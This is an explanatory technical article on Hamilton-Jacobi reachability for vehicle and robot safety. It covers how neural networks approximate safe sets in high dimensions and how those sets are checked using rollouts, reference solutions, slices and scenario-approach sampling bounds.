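# Statistical validation of learned safe sets when the true safe set is unknown

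## What is a safe set, and why can it not be computed exactly in high dimensions?

In control theory, the safe set of a system is the set of states from which some choice of control keeps the system out of failure. An engineer who has this set knows how close to danger a vehicle can come before it must begin an evasive manoeuvre, and doesn't need to intervene earlier. For systems with few state variables, engineers compute the set numerically on a grid. Beyond about five or six variables, the grid becomes too large for any computer, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the set instead. They then have no exact set to compare the approximation with. Statistical validation uses simulated trials to try to bound how much of the approximate set is wrong.

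### A car and a disc

Take a car that moves on a plane at constant speed v and can only steer. Its *state* x consists of three numbers: the position (p_x, p_y) and the heading θ. Its *control* u is the rate at which it turns. The *dynamics*, the rule by which the state changes over time, are

ṗ_x = v cos θ,  ṗ_y = v sin θ,  θ̇ = u.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses this car as a test case. The car moves at v = 0.6 m/s with a turn rate between −1.1 and 1.1 radians per second, and must not touch a disc of radius R = 0.25 m at the origin. The *failure set* is the set of states in which the car is on the disc, including its edge.

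A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. At full lock the car drives a circle of radius 0.6/1.1, about 0.55 m. If it is heading straight for the centre of the disc from 0.5 m away, it is still a quarter of a metre from the edge, but even its hardest turn takes it inside the disc, to 0.19 m from the centre. To avoid a collision in a head-on approach, the car must start its hardest turn before it gets within 0.58 m of the centre.

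The safe set contains every state from which some control avoids failure throughout the time horizon T. The remaining states make up the *backward reachable tube*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this tube from the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon. Safety analysis needs the tube because it also has to account for failures before then.

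Lin and Bansal's larger test case has three such cars on the plane, each steered separately. The state has nine numbers, three per car, and the failure set contains every state in which any two cars are within 0.25 m of each other. All three cars steer cooperatively to avoid a crash. This nine-dimensional system has become a standard benchmark for learned safe sets.

### The value function

Whether a state is safe is a yes-or-no question, and such questions are awkward to compute with. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory behind these methods, replaces the question with a margin. Let l(x) be the distance from the car to the edge of the disc, counted as negative inside it. For three cars, l(x) is the smallest distance between any pair, minus R. The *value function* V is the worst margin that the system will meet under the best possible control:

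V(x, t) = max over all controls u(·) of [ min over times τ from t to T of l(x(τ)) ].

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since a best control may not exist. V(x) without a time means V(x, 0), the value at the start. The safe set is where V > 0, and the tube is where V ≤ 0. With a horizon of two seconds, the head-on car at 0.5 m has an l of 0.25 and a V of about −0.06, so it is in the tube. At 0.8 m, l is 0.55 and V is about 0.17, so it is in the safe set.

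The inequality is strict because the edge of the disc counts as failure. The cars here face no disturbance, such as wind or a hostile pilot. For systems that do, *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows by counterexample that the rule can fail at V = 0 unless the disturbance meets a convexity condition, which earlier statements of the theorem left out.

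Nobody can find V by trying every control from every state. Dynamic programming gives an equation for it instead, the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, t),  l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, t) = max over u of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u), and f stands for the dynamics.

The Hamiltonian H is the fastest rate at which steering can raise the value V as the state moves. Adding ∂V/∂t, the rate of change due to time alone, gives the total rate at which V changes along the best course. The difference l − V is the current margin minus the worst margin to come. It is never negative, because V is a minimum over a period that includes the present.

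A minimum of zero means that neither quantity is negative and at least one is zero. When the worst margin is still to come, V is less than l, and V stays constant while the car follows its best course, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. When the worst margin is the current one, V equals l, and from here on V can only stay constant or rise. The condition at time T holds because no time is left, so the worst margin to come is the current one.

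The same equation yields the steering. For the single car,

H = v cos θ · ∂V/∂p_x + v sin θ · ∂V/∂p_y + 1.1 · |∂V/∂θ|,

and the best control is to turn at full lock in whichever direction increases V. An engineer who has V therefore has both the safe set and a policy that keeps the car in it.

### Why grids fail

The classical solver lays a grid over the state space, sets V = l at time T, and steps backwards, updating V at every grid point. The result is an approximation at any finite grid spacing, but it converges to the true V as the spacing shrinks. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, treats this approximation as the closest practical substitute for ground truth.

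For the single car, Lin and Bansal computed their reference solution on a grid with 101 points per axis, which is 101³ or about 1.03 million values and takes a few megabytes. The same resolution for three cars requires 101⁹ values, about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. At four bytes each, one copy of V takes more than four million terabytes, and the solver has to update all of it at every time step. A coarser grid of two million values would have only five points on each of the nine axes, far too few to locate the boundary of a 0.25 m collision zone. Finer grids also require shorter time steps, so running time grows faster than storage.

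Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware. Their five-dimensional example, a car on a race track, uses a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, even with only 13 points for speed and 17 for turn rate.

Some problems can be solved with fewer variables. Two cars have six state variables between them, but only their relative position and heading matter, so three suffice. For three vehicles, a common shortcut solves each pair separately and combines the resulting tubes. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) shows that this shortcut can miss collisions. In its version of the nine-dimensional problem, two aircraft flee a hostile third, and the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide from some starting positions that look safe for every pair. Measuring everything relative to one vehicle keeps these interactions but leaves six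 variables, so a grid with 101 points per axis would hold about 10¹² values.

### Training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a number Ṽ(x, t). In nine dimensions there are no examples with correct answers to train on, so DeepReach uses the variational inequality itself. It draws states at random, computes Ṽ and its derivatives there, and puts them into the left-hand side of the inequality. The result, called the *residual*, is zero for the true V, and training adjusts the network to make the size of the residual small for Ṽ. A separate penalty ties Ṽ to l at time T, where the answer is known. Without this penalty, the network could settle on a useless solution such as a constant. Training starts at time T and works backwards so that the known values spread to earlier times.

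The network uses sine activation functions because the residual and the steering policy both depend on its derivatives. The more common piecewise-linear activations would make those derivatives piecewise constant.

On a three-dimensional pursuit problem, Bansal and Tomlin's network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Training took about 16 hours on this problem and 20 hours on the nine-dimensional one, whereas a grid would have needed 10¹² times as many points for the second. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that the value functions of many robotic systems have a simpler structure than the systems' dimension suggests, and they do not conclude that their method avoids exponential growth in computation in general. Later solvers handle more dimensions, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) covers benchmark problems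 with up to 80 state variables.

None of this guarantees that Ṽ is right at any given state. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network recovers the true V only if the residual is zero over the whole domain, which never happens in practice. Training checks finitely many points and leaves some error at most of them. The standard penalty also treats errors in both directions alike, so Ṽ can exceed V and be positive where V is negative. In Lin and Bansal's simulations of the three-car system, cars steered by their trained network collided from some states to which it had given positive values. Either the network overestimated the value of those states or it steered badly from safe ones, and nobody can tell which without the true V. Formal proofs about networks exist, but only under restrictions that most of these systems do not meet.

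### What a simulation can show

Like V, the learned Ṽ comes with a steering rule: choose the control that increases Ṽ fastest. Call this learned policy π̃. A *rollout* is a simulated trajectory from a chosen starting state under π̃, and J(x) is the worst margin along it:

J(x) = min over times τ from 0 to T of l(x(τ)), with π̃ steering.

V(x) is the best worst-case margin over all controls.
The policy π̃ produces one of those controls, so J(x) ≤ V(x).

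If J(x) > 0, then V(x) > 0. One collision-free rollout therefore proves that its starting state is truly safe, even if the network steered poorly, provided that the simulator matches the real dynamics and no disturbance interferes. Equivalently, if V(x) ≤ 0, every rollout from x fails.

The converse does not hold, because a car can start in a safe state and still collide under a poor policy. If the car starts 0.8 m from the centre of the disc and heads straight at it, V is 0.17 and the state is safe. A policy that drives on for 0.1 m before turning hard gets past with a margin of 0.09, but one that drives on for 0.3 m turns too late and hits the disc.

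So there are three sets to keep apart.

| Set | Condition | How to decide whether a state belongs |
|---|---|---|
| True safe set | V(x) > 0 | Solve the variational inequality, which is out of reach in nine dimensions |
| Policy-safe set | J(x) > 0 | Simulate one trajectory |
| Claimed set | Ṽ(x) > δ | Evaluate the network once |

The level δ starts at zero, and a user may raise it to shrink the claimed set. This correction is called the level shift. The policy-safe set always lies inside the true safe set, but the claimed set may extend outside both. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, note that the policy-safe set is the largest set guaranteed to contain no failures under π̃. Computing it exactly would require simulations from infinitely many states, which is why the network's estimate, which takes little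 computation, remains useful and why its errors matter.

### Two kinds of error

A *false-safe* state is truly unsafe but included in the claimed set, and a *false-unsafe* state is truly safe but left out of it. The two errors have different consequences when a safety filter uses the set. In the simplest arrangement, the filter lets an ordinary controller drive and switches to π̃ only when the state reaches the boundary of the claimed set. In a false-safe state the filter does nothing, and by the time it acts, no steering can keep the vehicle safe. In a false-unsafe state it acts too early, and the vehicle loses some room to manoeuvre.

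Wang and colleagues measured both error rates for several methods on their five-dimensional race car, using the grid solution as the reference. One learned method, a neural control barrier function, had a false-safe rate of zero and a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%. The car never crashed with it and passed about 90 gates per run, compared with 80 using the reference set. A hand-derived barrier function that ignored the limits on acceleration had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, and the car crashed in 32 of 100 runs. The comparison is rough because the two methods differ in more than their error rates, and excluding safe states might have reduced performance more on a tighter track, but false-safe errors are clearly the more dangerous kind.

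Both rates require a reference set. For their second vehicle, which has seven state variables, Wang and colleagues had none and could report neither.

### Sampling, ε and β

What remains possible is to sample. The tester draws starting states at random from a region of interest, usually uniformly, and keeps those where Ṽ(x) > δ. The draws must be *independent*, meaning that no draw influences another, and all must follow the same distribution. The tester then simulates a rollout from each of the N states and counts the number k that fail. The result is a statement with two separate probabilities in it:

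with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, a new state drawn from the claimed set is truly unsafe with probability at most ε.

The *violation rate* ε bounds the fraction of states in the claimed set that may be unsafe, measured under the distribution the tester sampled from. With uniform sampling, ε = 0.001 allows at most one thousandth of the claimed set's volume to be unsafe.

A sample may by chance miss the unsafe regions, and the stated bound can then be false. The number β limits how often this would happen if the tester repeated the whole experiment with fresh samples, and 1 − β is called the *confidence*. In their 2022 experiments, Lin and Bansal set ε to 10⁻³ and β to 10⁻¹⁶. With these values, an unlucky sample is practically impossible, but the bound still permits up to one in a thousand states to be unsafe.

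## How can a learned safe set be tested without the true one?

Without the true safe set, a learned one can be tested using rollouts of the learned policy, systems whose exact safe set can be found by another method, two-dimensional slices through the state space, or sets of states that some sampled control keeps safe. These tests detect different errors, so a network can do well on one and badly on another.

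### Rollouts of the learned policy

Rollouts work in any number of dimensions, so studies of large systems often use them as the reference. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) drew a million starting states uniformly and counted as truly safe those from which the learned policy avoids failure. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith et al., 2026) did the same for a 12-dimensional race between two drones. The "ground truth" in both papers is J, which may be well below V.

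Such a comparison measures whether Ṽ agrees with π̃. Suppose π̃ crashes from half of the states in the true safe set, and Ṽ is negative at exactly those states. The claimed set then matches the policy-safe set, so the network gets a perfect score even though its claimed set leaves out half of the true safe set.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* therefore also reports the success rate, the share of all sampled states from which the policy avoids failure. Apart from sampling error, this share is a lower bound on the volume of the true safe set. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the rate was 4.8%, and it is unknown how far the true figure lies above that. Most of the random starts could not be saved, because gravity soon pulled the quadrotor past its limit on vertical speed. A carefully tuned planner that searched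 over sampled controls reached 2.1%.

Another of its tests shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. Two vehicles had to pass each other in a narrow passage, from starting states that were safe by construction. The network classified all of these states as safe, and its policy failed in 286 of 100,000 rollouts, or 0.29% of the states classified as safe. The study calculates its false positive rate by dividing by the number of failed rollouts instead, which gives 286/286, or 100%. None of the 286 starting states was a false-safe state, because a better policy could have avoided failure from each of them.

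### Systems with a known answer

To tell a wrong value from bad steering, a tester needs the true V. A few high-dimensional systems provide it because they reduce to smaller problems. The best known has two aircraft flying in a plane at the same constant speed v, an evader and a pursuer. *HJRNO* (2025) describes the system first with three numbers per aircraft, six in all, and then from the evader's point of view. Let Δx and Δy be the pursuer's position minus the evader's, and θₑ and θₚ the two headings. The relative state is

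x₁ = Δx cos θₑ + Δy sin θₑ,  x₂ = −Δx sin θₑ + Δy cos θₑ,  x₃ = θₚ − θₑ.

So x₁ is how far ahead of the evader the pursuer is, x₂ how far to its left, and x₃ the difference in heading. With turn rates ωₑ and ωₚ, the relative dynamics, as *NeHMO* (2026) gives them, are

ẋ₁ = −v + v cos x₃ + ωₑx₂,  ẋ₂ = v sin x₃ − ωₑx₁,  ẋ₃ = ωₚ − ωₑ.

The terms ωₑx₂ and −ωₑx₁ appear because the frame of reference turns with the evader. The three-variable version is a benchmark called Air3D, and the six-variable version is Air6D.

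Givens and colleagues solved Air3D on a grid with 81 points per axis. They then drew 395,678 states of Air6D, converted each to relative coordinates, and compared the grid's value with that of a network trained on all six variables. The training did not use this reduction, so the comparison measures the errors of learning in six dimensions. DeepReach misclassified 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe in Air3D and 1.23% in Air6D, although the two describe the same encounter. The sampled regions differ somewhat, which may account for part of the gap.

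A cruder check uses the problem's symmetry and needs no reference solution. *NeHMO* notes that mirroring an encounter leaves its value unchanged: V(x₁, x₂, x₃) = V(x₁, −x₂, −x₃). If Ṽ differs between a state and its mirror image, at least one of the two values is wrong. Agreement proves little, since both values can be wrong by the same amount.

A solved game also provides optimal opponents. *MADR* (2025) uses a similar six-variable pursuit game between small robots, solved by dynamic programming. It tests evaders and pursuers from different methods against one another and against the optimal ones. Its own learned policies came close to optimal play.

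The largest benchmark with a known answer is the publisher–subscriber system. In its 40-variable form, no control affects the publisher x₀, and each of 39 subscribers xᵢ has a control uᵢ between −0.5 and 0.5:

ẋ₀ = a x₀,  ẋᵢ = −x₀ + a xᵢ + b uᵢ − γ x₀² xᵢ,

with a = −0.5, b = 0.4 and γ = 20. The task is to reach a target region, where x₀² plus the mean of the xᵢ² is below r² = 0.25², so here V > 0 means that the target is within reach.

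Lee and colleagues derive the answer in a few steps. The publisher's path is x₀(s) = x₀(0)eᵃˢ whatever the controls do. Once that path is known, each subscriber follows a linear equation of its own. Without control it would be at some point x̄ᵢ(s) at time s, and its control can move it from there by at most a distance d(s), which is the same for all subscribers. The best control brings it as close to zero as this allows, so

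V(x) = ½ [ r² − min over s of ( x₀(s)² + (1/39) Σ max(|x̄ᵢ(s)| − d(s), 0)² ) ].

The 40-dimensional problem reduces to a search over one number, the arrival time s. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, the network wrongly accepted 2.3% of the states that cannot reach the target when the problem had 40 variables, and 2.1% when it had 80.

These low error rates are weaker evidence of scaling than the number of variables suggests. The formula exists because the subscribers never affect one another, whereas the three cars in the nine-dimensional benchmark have to avoid each other. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) needed 2.8 hours of training for the 40-variable system and 5 hours for a seven-variable race car. They conclude that the amount of computation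 depends mainly on the problem's complexity and much less on its dimension.

For other systems, the true safe set is known in part of the state space. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, study a quadrotor with ten state variables that flies among spheres between a floor and a ceiling. Far from every sphere, its safety depends only on its height and vertical speed. With a vertical acceleration of up to 1 m/s², a quadrotor sinking at 1 m/s needs half a metre to stop, so it is unsafe if it is closer than that to the floor. Jang and Xiao sampled a million states far from the spheres, and their network classified no unsafe state as safe.

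When a problem doesn't reduce exactly to smaller ones, its parts still give a one-sided test. A state that is unsafe with respect to one obstacle, or one pair of vehicles, is also unsafe in the full problem, so a network that labels it safe is wrong. But a state that is safe in every part can still be unsafe in the full problem, as Bansal and Tomlin found with three aircraft. For a car among disc-shaped obstacles, Jang and Xiao combined almost exact solutions for each disc on its own, and the result still contained unsafe states in every setting with several discs. In dead ends formed by arcs of discs, the car collided in 1.3% of rollouts.

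### Slices

A slice fixes all but two of the coordinates, or ties several together, so that the boundary of the claimed set becomes a curve on a plane. Only the starting states must lie on the slice, and trajectories may leave it. Lee and colleagues used 100 slices of the publisher–subscriber system. In each slice, they varied the publisher and a group of subscribers that shared one value, and held the other subscribers fixed. They measured the distance between the learned boundary and the exact one, and counted the curves that made up each boundary.

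The methods ranked differently on the slices than on the whole volume. The method of Feng and colleagues, which adds labels from sampled control sequences to DeepReach's training, had the best whole-volume scores of the four methods tested. Its claimed set overlapped 98.3% with the policy-safe one, and only 0.25% of the claimed states failed. But the claimed set's boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of the slices and was missing in 9%. Lee and colleagues' own network had more failures among its claimed states, 3.04%, but the wrong number of curves in only 27% of the slices.

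A slice takes up practically none of a 40-dimensional volume, so a uniform sample almost never lands near one and can miss errors there. If the system mostly operates in states where most subscribers share a value, the slices are the better guide. Otherwise, the volume scores are the better guide.

The level sets of a learned value function can also look more or less regular depending on the slice. In the drone race, Deglurkar and colleagues show one slice with a common flight situation, where the level sets have regular shapes. In a second slice, where the drone is descending, they are irregular, and raising δ is a poor way to correct them.

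Without a reference solution, comparing slices shows only whether the networks agree. Lee and colleagues trained their method on a 13-dimensional quadrotor at several learning rates, and the safe area on each slice varied by less than one percentage point. Networks trained the same way can share a mistake, and Lee and colleagues describe this result as consistency, not accuracy.

### Sampled controls as a reference

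Any control that avoids failure proves its starting state safe, so a tester need not rely on π̃ alone. Jang and Xiao build a reference set for their quadrotor by simulating 1,027 control sequences from each state, all fixed in advance without feedback. Of these, 1,024 are random sequences that hold each control constant for a short time, and three are simple heuristics. A state belongs to the reference set if at least one sequence avoids every obstacle for one second. The reference set is an inner bound, meaning that it lies wholly inside the true safe set.

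One test setting uses rooms measuring 24 by 24 metres, each with 41 to 59 spheres. DeepReach, one of the methods compared, was trained separately for each room. Of the states it classified as safe, 99.3% lay in the reference set, yet its own policy collided from 13% of the states it classified as safe.

At most about 0.7% of the claimed states were false-safe, meaning they lay outside the true safe set. The policy-safe set was much smaller and left out 13% of the claimed states. So for at least 12% of the claimed states, a safe control existed but the learned policy did not find it.

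A likely reason is that the claimed set depends on the sign of Ṽ, while the policy depends on its slope. Suppose Ṽ has a ripple with amplitude 0.02 and wavelength 0.05 m. The ripple can change the sign only where Ṽ would otherwise be within 0.02 of zero. But the ripple's slope reaches 2.5 per metre, while the distance to an obstacle changes by at most 1 per metre, so the ripple can reverse the steering almost anywhere. This network had also received only the amount of training used for a much smaller room.

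For anyone who intends to steer with π̃, 13% is the relevant figure. It is weak evidence about the set itself, which a better fallback controller could in principle still use. A correction based on rollouts of π̃ cannot distinguish errors in the set from shortcomings of π̃. After Jang and Xiao raised δ far enough for the DeepReach set to pass their statistical test, the set contained only 4% of the sampled states in the large room.

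A sampled reference set misses some safe states. If one random sequence in a hundred avoids the obstacles, 1,024 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If only one in a thousand does, all 1,024 fail with probability 0.999¹⁰²⁴, about 36%. Sampling is most likely to miss states that need a precise manoeuvre, many of which lie near the boundary. A state in the learned set but outside the reference set may therefore be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a manoeuvre that sampling didn't find.

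Sampling can miss safe states, as Feng and colleagues' race car example shows. At speeds above 6 m/s, a planner that tried 100 control sequences in each of ten rounds kept the car safe from 69.4% of starting states, while the learned policy did so from 76.9%. Both figures are lower bounds on the share of safe states, so a tester can count a state as safe if either method avoids failure from it.

Recovery is the fraction of the reference set that a method labels safe. It also needs caution when the reference set is an inner bound, because that set omits the hardest safe states. In the large room, DeepReach recovered 99.8% of the reference set but collided in 13% of rollouts. Jang and Xiao's network, trained to err on the conservative side, recovered 96.4% and collided in 0.025% of rollouts.

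### Errors in the grid solution

Even where a grid solution exists, it has errors. Jang and Xiao computed one for a car among discs, with a spacing of 0.011 in position and 128 headings. The policy derived from it still collided in 0.09% of rollouts. The grid solution needed a level shift of 0.014 to 0.044, depending on the setting, to pass the same statistical test as the networks. Its claimed set reaches up to the true boundary, where the finite steps in space and time matter most.

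Jang and Xiao checked the solution by refining the grid, comparing its values with rollouts, and running an independent solver. From these checks they set a tolerance of 0.02, and they count a state claimed to be safe as false-safe only if it is unsafe by more than that. They report no false-safe states for their network, but this doesn't rule out errors smaller than the tolerance. For comparison, the smallest discs in their training scenes have a radius of 0.08.

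The errors can be much larger in games against an opponent. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* includes a four-variable game in which a vehicle avoids a hostile human. In 20,000 rollouts of each method's own policies, 1,569 states that the grid solver labeled safe ended in collision, compared with 206 for the network. The paper attributes the errors to sharp changes in the value function, which arise because the vehicle can change speed while the human can turn faster. Some of the 1,569 may be safe states from which the grid solver's policy failed to avoid a collision. Either way, a grid solution is feasible in four dimensions but isn't guaranteed to be a usable reference.

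### Overlap and collision scores

Many studies summarise the comparison with a reference in one number, the *intersection over union* (IoU). It divides the volume that two sets share by the volume they cover together, so identical sets score 1. Suppose the true backward reachable tube has a volume of 100. A learned tube of volume 95 that lies inside it scores 0.95 but leaves 5 units of unsafe states in the claimed safe set. A learned tube of volume 105 that contains the true one also scores about 0.95 (100/105), but it produces no false-safe states.

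Givens and colleagues' results show the effect in practice. Their method, ConDR, favours errors on the safe side.

| System | Method | IoU of the tubes | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 0.59% |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.71% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 0.950 | 1.23% | 0.32% |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.924 | 0.06% | 0.65% |

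On Air6D, DeepReach has the higher IoU but also twenty times the rate of dangerous errors. The tube fills only 7.4% of the sampled region, so marking even a small percentage of the safe states as unsafe misclassifies a large volume compared with the tube. These harmless errors therefore dominate the IoU.

The IoU also depends on whether a study compares the tubes or the safe sets. In Air3D, the true tube, which contains the unsafe states, fills 8.6% of the region. A network that labeled every state safe would therefore have an IoU of 0 for the tubes but 0.914 for the safe sets. An IoU is hard to interpret without the volume of the set and the two error rates.

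Collision rates in use are closer to what an engineer cares about, but they depend on where the runs start. For Air3D, Givens and colleagues chose starting states that the grid solution marks as safe, so every collision was avoidable, up to the grid's own error. The evader flew straight ahead until the learned filter intervened, while the pursuer turned towards it as fast as it could. The aircraft collided in 17.8% of runs without a filter, 4.6% with DeepReach's filter and none with ConDR's. For three cars, no such starting states are available, so collisions may have been unavoidable in some runs. The rates were 15.5% without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. The ranking is clear, but it is unknown how many of the remaining collisions a perfect filter would have prevented.

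## What does a sample with no failures prove?

Suppose a tester draws N states from a claimed set, simulates the learned policy from each one and sees no failure. The set may still contain unsafe states, but the larger the unsafe part, the less likely a sample is to miss it. A short calculation turns this into a bound.

### A set fixed in advance

Let p be the fraction of the claimed set from which π̃ fails, under the distribution that the tester samples from. A random state passes with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of passing such a set at or below β, the tester needs

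(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)), or roughly (1/ε) ln(1/β).

With β = 0.05, for example, 100 rollouts without a failure are enough to bound p by 3%. The policy fails from every truly unsafe state, so the unsafe fraction of the set is at most p, and the same bound applies to it.

This calculation doesn't use the number of state variables or any property of the network. It does assume that the tester fixed the set before drawing the sample. If the tester sees some failures and then raises δ until the claimed set excludes them, the remaining sample has no failures by construction, and the argument above no longer applies. Raising δ is the obvious way to repair a learned safe set, so it matters how much the bound weakens when the sample also determines the set.

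### The scenario approach

Control theorists studied sampling bounds long before anyone trained networks on safe sets. *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, derives explicit minimum sample sizes for checking how robust a control system is. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) also uses samples to choose the design. The scenario approach deals with designs that must satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each situation that might arise.

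In its standard form, the designer chooses d numbers, collected in a vector z, to

minimise cᵀz subject to z ∈ Z_ω for every situation ω,

where each set Z_ω is convex. The *scenario program* keeps only the constraints for N situations drawn at random and solves the problem with those. Its solution z_N satisfies all N sampled constraints but may violate others. The quantity of interest is p(z_N), the probability that z_N violates the constraint of a newly drawn situation. Since z_N depends on the sample, p(z_N) is itself random.

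Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the probability that a solution violates a new random constraint by counting *support constraints*, those whose removal would change the solution. A convex program with d variables has at most d of them. One of their examples takes 1,650 random points in the plane and looks for the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three variables (slope, height and half-width), so d is 3. Three of the points determine the strip, and removing any of the other 1,647 would leave it unchanged, so those points act as a test that the strip has passed.

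The theorem makes this precise:

P( p(z_N) > ε ) ≤ Σ from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability ε. For the strip, with d = 3 and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 10⁻⁵. With confidence 0.99999, then, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points.

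The bound is exact for problems that have d support constraints with probability one, as the strip does. The smallest disc around the points also has three variables, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine it, so the formula gives only an upper bound for discs. Calafiore and Campi's earlier bound was C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. For the strip it gives 48.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the newer bound reduces the required sample from 8,675 to 2,942.

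*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) studies the simple case of finding the smallest number that none of N random scores exceeds. The answer is the largest score. This problem has a single variable, so only the i = 0 term remains in the sum, and the bound is (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is the same as the elementary bound, even though the sample now determines the solution.

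The choice does not weaken the guarantee here. Let q be the level that a new score exceeds with probability exactly ε. The largest sampled score lies below q only if all N scores do, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. On average, a new score exceeds the largest of N earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

The bound holds for any distribution, and *On Repetitive Scenario Design* points out that it depends on the structure of the problem only through d, the number of values the designer chooses. In a level shift the designer chooses only δ, so d is 1 both for the single car with three state variables and for the three cars with nine.

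### The ideal correction

In their 2022 paper, Lin and Bansal use this to correct a learned value function. They first define the correction that they would make if they could simulate every state in the region of interest X:

δ* = max over x in X of { Ṽ(x) : J(x) ≤ 0 }.

This is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails. If the failing states had learned values of −0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, δ* would be 0.2. Cutting Ṽ at this level leaves only truly safe states:

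1. Suppose that some state x′ has Ṽ(x′) > δ* but is truly unsafe, so V(x′) ≤ 0.
2. No policy does better than the best control, so J(x′) ≤ V(x′) ≤ 0, and π̃ fails from x′.
3. So x′ is one of the states over which δ* takes the maximum, and Ṽ(x′) ≤ δ*. This contradicts the first step.

The proof makes no assumption about how good Ṽ is. A bad network only makes the correction δ* large and the remaining set small or even empty. δ* can also be negative. If every failing state has a learned value below −0.1, the claimed set can safely grow to include every state with a learned value above −0.1.

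Lin and Bansal describe the result as the largest safe set that a uniform shift can recover. This is true of the policy-safe states, since at any lower level the claimed set would include a state from which π̃ fails. But a different policy might keep the system safe from that state, so the set claimed at a lower level could also contain only truly safe states.

Nobody can compute δ* for a system like the three cars. Doing so would require searching a continuous nine-dimensional region and running a simulation from each candidate state to see whether π̃ fails. Neither Ṽ nor J is a convex function of the state, so a search that climbs towards higher values can get stuck at a local maximum.

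Sampling gives an estimate δ̂, the highest learned value among the failing states in the sample. This estimate cannot exceed δ*, because the sample is part of X. Any error therefore makes the correction too small, which is the dangerous direction.

The scenario theorem bounds the share of states that fail and have Ṽ(x) > δ̂. It applies because δ* is the smallest number g such that Ṽ(x) ≤ g for every failing state x. For any given state this constraint is linear in g, however complicated the network is, so finding δ* is a convex program with one variable. The theorem doesn't bound the gap between δ̂ and δ*, which may be large if Ṽ is very wrong in a very small region.

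### The sampling loop

Lin and Bansal's algorithm raises the level in rounds:

1. Set δ to −∞, so that the claimed set is the whole region X.
2. Draw N states independently and uniformly from the states where Ṽ(x) > δ. To do this, draw from X, evaluate the network, and discard every state at or below the level.
3. Simulate π̃ from each of the N states.
4. If any rollout fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failing states and return to step 2 with fresh draws.
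5. If no rollout fails, stop and return the current δ as δ̂.

The algorithm also stops after a maximum number of rounds, but in that case Lin and Bansal give no guarantee. If it ends with a clean batch, then with probability at least 1 − β,

P( V(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ P( J(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ ε for a state x drawn uniformly from the returned set.

Lin and Bansal prove this by applying the scenario theorem to the last batch. The elementary bound would also work, because the loop fixed the level before drawing that batch. The first round also gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. By the one-variable theorem, the states that fail and lie above the first cut make up at most a fraction ε of the region X. If the claimed set fills half of X, they may make up as much as 2ε of the claimed set.

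Every extra round gives a bad set another chance to pass, so the guarantee for the last batch doesn't automatically cover the whole procedure. Testing several sets in turn calls for a small adjustment to β. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run a similar loop during a drone race. The loop starts with a ball of states centred on the point nearest to the drone's current state on the boundary of a set they have already certified, and it shrinks the ball whenever a rollout fails. They treat the earlier rounds as construction and only the final clean batch as verification, and they leave a guarantee covering both to future work.

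Lin and Bansal report that their loop usually ends within three or four rounds, and they suggest that a better network makes it end sooner. However, the network appears to have little influence, by a symmetry argument. If we ignore the fact that each cut shrinks the set from which the next batch comes, the loop makes at least k cuts only if the highest failing value rises with every batch from the first to the k-th. All orderings of k equal-sized batches are equally likely, so this has probability 1/k!. The expected number of rounds, including the final clean one, is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …, which is e, or about 2.7. Actual runs should take slightly longer, because each cut concentrates the next batch on a smaller set, where the remaining failures are easier to hit.

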